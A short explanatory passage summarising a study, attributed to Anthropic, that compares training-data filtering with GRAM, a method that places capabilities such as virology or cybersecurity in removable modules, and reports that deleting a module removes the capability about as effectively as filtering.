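Anthropic compared filtering the training data with GRAM, a method that assigns capabilities to removable modules during training. They trained a language model on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed its capability about as effectively as never training on the relevant data, without reducing general performance. Restoring the knowledge through further training was also about as hard as it was for a model trained on filtered data. These results are much stronger evidence of removal than a probe's output or a low exam score. However, the developer has to choose which capabilities will be removable before training the model.
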